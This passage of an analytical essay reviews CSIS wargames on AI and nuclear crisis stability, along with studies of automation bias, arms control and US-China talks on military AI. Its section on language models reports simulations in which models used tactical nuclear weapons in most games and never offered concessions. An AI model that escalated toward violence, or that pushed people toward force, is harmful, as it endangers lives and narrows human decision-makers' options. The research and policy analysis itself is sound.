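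Each team wrote a single plan, so the 580 players produced only 115 data points. That is about 29 for each condition, the same as the number of players in the whole CSIS experiment. Because teammates discussed their plans, counting teams rather than players keeps a persuasive player from affecting more than one observation, but it also leaves some of the comparisons fairly weak. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario could easily be chance. Schneider and colleagues' counts by location imply that 97 teams played the second scenario, so the 9 percent that used nuclear weapons were only eight or nine teams. All of them had the exploit, though. If half of the teams had it and it made no difference, the chance of such a one-sided split would be less than 1 in 100.

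It is harder to say whether those teams were overconfident, because a team with a good chance of disabling an enemy's nuclear forces has a real advantage and might use it after a sober calculation. Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of them wrote one into their plans anyway, and many made it central.

Early in the crisis, players in both games turned to diplomacy, gathered intelligence and tried to avoid provoking the other side, whatever the researchers had told them about technology. Neither game showed that uncertainty pushed players towards nuclear weapons.

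Once the fighting was serious, players facing uncertainty struck harder in the CSIS game but showed restraint in the cyber game. The most likely explanation is that they were uncertain about different things. A vulnerable team in the cyber game doubted whether its own weapons would work, which is a good reason to avoid a fight. The unknown group in the CSIS game didn't know how its opponent would make decisions, but it had no reason to doubt its own missiles and could still hope to settle the matter by force.

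The cyber game also revealed a danger that CSIS's measures would have missed. To protect themselves against hacking, some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch. One team delegated this authority in the first scenario, telling its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. These teams would look restrained if judged by the number of missiles they fired, but they made accidental nuclear war more likely. CSIS recorded how hard players hit Purple and how risky they thought it was, but not what they did with their own nuclear forces.

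CSIS also did not test a clear advantage, the condition that proved most dangerous in the cyber game. Players who learned that Green's AI was well ahead might have been bolder than the group that had to guess.

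## Do the recommendations follow from the evidence?

"Algorithmic Stability" recommends that the United States and its allies experiment more with AI in crisis decisions, study how to fight a rival's battle network, and begin talks on arms control for algorithms. Two games with 29 players are not enough on their own to justify all three recommendations, but other research is relevant to them, and some of it is better evidence than the games.

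### Experiment more, worry less

CSIS wants national security officials to "stop worrying about Skynet", the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and build software that helps staff handle the large volume of information in a crisis. The Pentagon already runs the Global Information Dominance Exercises, which connect its combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in each region or field). The exercises test whether the commands can handle a crisis over a shared network run partly by AI. CSIS would add allies and civilian agencies, such as the State and Treasury departments, to these exercises. As a simple first step, it suggests finding out how each agency chooses flexible deterrent options and how the National Security Council evaluates them.

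The advice to worry less rests on the null results, which were too imprecise to support it, and on the argument that a model trained on past data will seldom predict anything as rare as a war. If the model did make a mistake, a person would almost certainly be involved in the decision, because senior leaders are unlikely to let an algorithm make every decision during a crisis.

The point about probability is correct as far as it goes. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system watches for a signal, such as missile crews leaving their barracks, that appears before 90 percent of attacks and on 5 percent of other days. When the signal appears, the chance of an attack is

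(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percent. A system that reports the likeliest explanation will report that nothing is wrong.

But nobody would want a warning system to work that way, because missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm. If the developers count a missed attack as 1,000 times worse, the system should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,001. A 1.8 percent chance is about 18 times that. Over 100,000 days the system would still sound the alarm about 5,085 times, but because war is rare, only 90 of those alarms would be real.

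How dangerous this is depends on what an alarm does. If it wakes an officer, 55 false alarms for every real one may be tolerable. If it launched missiles, a false alarm would be about as bad as a missed attack, and the system should launch only if an attack was more likely than not. So the argument depends heavily on the person who receives the alarm.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives one reason to expect a human to stay involved. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, CSIS describes the exercises it wants to expand as "human-on-the-loop", which usually means a person supervises the system and can step in but doesn't have to approve each action.

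### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought that if a rival's weapon killed American troops by mistake, retaliation was more deserved when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved.

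Survey answers only roughly predict behaviour in a crisis, but these suggest that AI does affect experts' decisions, in ways the CSIS games weren't designed to detect. The two effects are also opposed, since doubts about one's own AI might slow a rush to war, while anger at a rival's AI could turn an accident into a war.

People can be cautious about AI and still misjudge it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers could tell good advice from bad. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under,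 all with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where people could find the right answer by looking carefully, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested.

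They rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, as did the public. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

CSIS also calls for training officials in what AI can and can't do. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't establish that training made the difference. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, and people who knew more about AI didn't make significantly fewer of these errors once the researchers controlled for West Point attendance.

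Identifying aircraft is also very different from managing a nuclear crisis. A cadet can look at the wing again, but an officer who hears that a rival is preparing to launch may have nothing so simple to check. The study also measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they missed something because the machine raised no alarm. A model that treats war as a rare event will err by failing to raise an alarm, though its all-clear will nearly always be correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, so after years of correct all-clears, the officer may stop checking.

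### When language models play the leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated crises with no human players. Three leading language models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

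Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those cases the simulation's random accidents made the action more severe than the one the model chose.

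Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, reply that such games produce data about language models and little about people, whose judgement wargames exist to study. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

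League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest a different cause. In their game about a border dispute, models kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference between the studies explains why their results differ from Payne's.

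Panda and Reddie are right that none of this predicts what a president would do. But if crisis staff are going to use AI, how it behaves still matters. An adviser that never suggests a concession could narrow a leader's options even if the leader makes every decision. If League and Dawson are right, an official might cause this just by asking the software how to win.

The case for more experiments is therefore good, and stronger than the one CSIS makes from its own games, in which nobody had an AI adviser. A useful exercise would give AI advice to some staffs and not to others, plant errors in that advice, including missed warnings, and record who notices them. CSIS should wait for the results before advising people to stop worrying.

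### Fighting a network without blinding it

CSIS also wants the Pentagon to do more campaign analysis, which combines military history, wargames and computer models to study how whole campaigns unfold. Analysts would examine how to protect their own side's battle network while degrading the enemy's, which CSIS thinks could become the decisive part of a future war. They would also check whether current methods of planning and choosing targets still make sense.

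The games support this mainly through the players' discussions, which uncovered a real dilemma. Disrupting Purple's algorithms might slow its retaliation, but it could also leave Purple unable to tell what is happening, and a nuclear power in that position may assume the worst. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off a "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically.

The name comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but Horowitz describes the version found in most accounts. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. If an enemy had cut the General Staff's communications during a conventional war, a single false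 detection might have been enough to send that order.

Most states could face this danger even without a dead hand. Horowitz notes that where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk. Even before an attack, a rival that sees the Pentagon preparing to fight networks might delegate or automate its nuclear launches, as some vulnerable teams did in the cyber game by Schneider and colleagues. The preparations could therefore help create the danger that CSIS wants planners to avoid.

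Campaign analysis will be better at measuring the military gain than the nuclear risk. Suppose a strike on Purple's decision network would save 5,000 lives by weakening its next attack, and a nuclear war would kill 10 million people. On average, the strike would lose more lives than it saved if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 2,000. Analysts might estimate the 5,000 reasonably well, but no wargame could detect a 1 in 2,000 change in that risk, even with thousands of players. The studies are worth doing, but they will probably be more useful for identifying systems to leave alone than for calculating how hard to hit the others.

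### From open skies to open algorithms

The last recommendation is named after the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. CSIS thinks that limits on attacking the decision and processing layers of nuclear rivals may do more for deterrence than limits on the number of weapons. It also wants exercises and discussions outside formal diplomacy, including "Track 2" talks between experts and former officials. CSIS argues that Americans and Chinese should talk before a crisis over Taiwan, rather than after one, about how automated strike networks affect escalation.

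The unknown group gives this some support, because it wanted mutual clarity about AI and responded more harshly in the third round. If the harsher response also appears in a larger game, telling a rival more in advance would remove one reason to strike hard.

But states could adopt either openness or limits on targeting without the other. Openness also carries a risk, since the players who knew about Purple's AI were the ones who tended to target its processing and decision layers. That tendency may have been chance, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a description of how a country makes decisions also helps a rival disrupt them. States would be foolish to open their algorithms without some protection against attacks on them.

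Agreements of either kind would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting for whether a person must approve each strike, and the operator can change it after the inspectors leave. Even full access to a model wouldn't show how it would behave in a crisis unlike anything in its training. Horowitz adds that states have good reasons to refuse access, since it could expose their capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. A ban on attacks is a little easier to monitor because the victim may notice, but a system fed false data can look as if it has merely malfunctioned.

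Horowitz therefore favours confidence-building measures, which are less formal than treaties and rely on a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. One would be a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Another would be an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two navies were to notify each other and share information so that neither would misread the other's movements. Horowitz thinks it slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A version for AI would encourage states to tell each other about the autonomous systems they have deployed, at least in peacetime.

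He also suggests sharing safety technology that doesn't improve a weapon's performance. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It isn't clear what the AI equivalent would be.

These ideas have two problems. The countries most tempted to automate their nuclear forces are also the least likely to sign, as Horowitz acknowledges. And a government's explanation that its software caused an accident might not calm anybody. It could even make retaliation more likely, if Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg are right about how experts react to AI accidents.

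### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China was slow to make any promise about AI and nuclear weapons. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 60 countries adopted a non-binding pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not stated this position before, according to Çıtak (2024).

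Biden and Xi's promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons required little of either country. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither had been about to do so, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The promise was mainly valuable as a precedent, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) later urged Donald Trump and Xi to reaffirm it and discuss an AI hotline.

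Little followed for well over a year. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted the following May that no further talks had taken place. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries signed in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization", but the Chinese foreign minister's statement didn't mention nuclear arms control (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

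The US and China made more progress in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, an AI dialogue planned for November and a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

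That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one American official's description of a conversation, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred AI-generated targets in an hour is involved in each strike, but probably isn't checking many of the targets.

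The incident channel is closer to what the CSIS players wanted, since it gives officials somewhere to ask whether a strange move was deliberate. None of the announced steps limits attacks on decision or processing layers or requires either side to reveal anything about its software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the talks modest for now, with experts exchanging technical practices rather than negotiating an arms-control deal. A ban on attacking decision networks would be harder to negotiate, because both militaries would have to give up a kind of attack that CSIS also wants the Pentagon to study.
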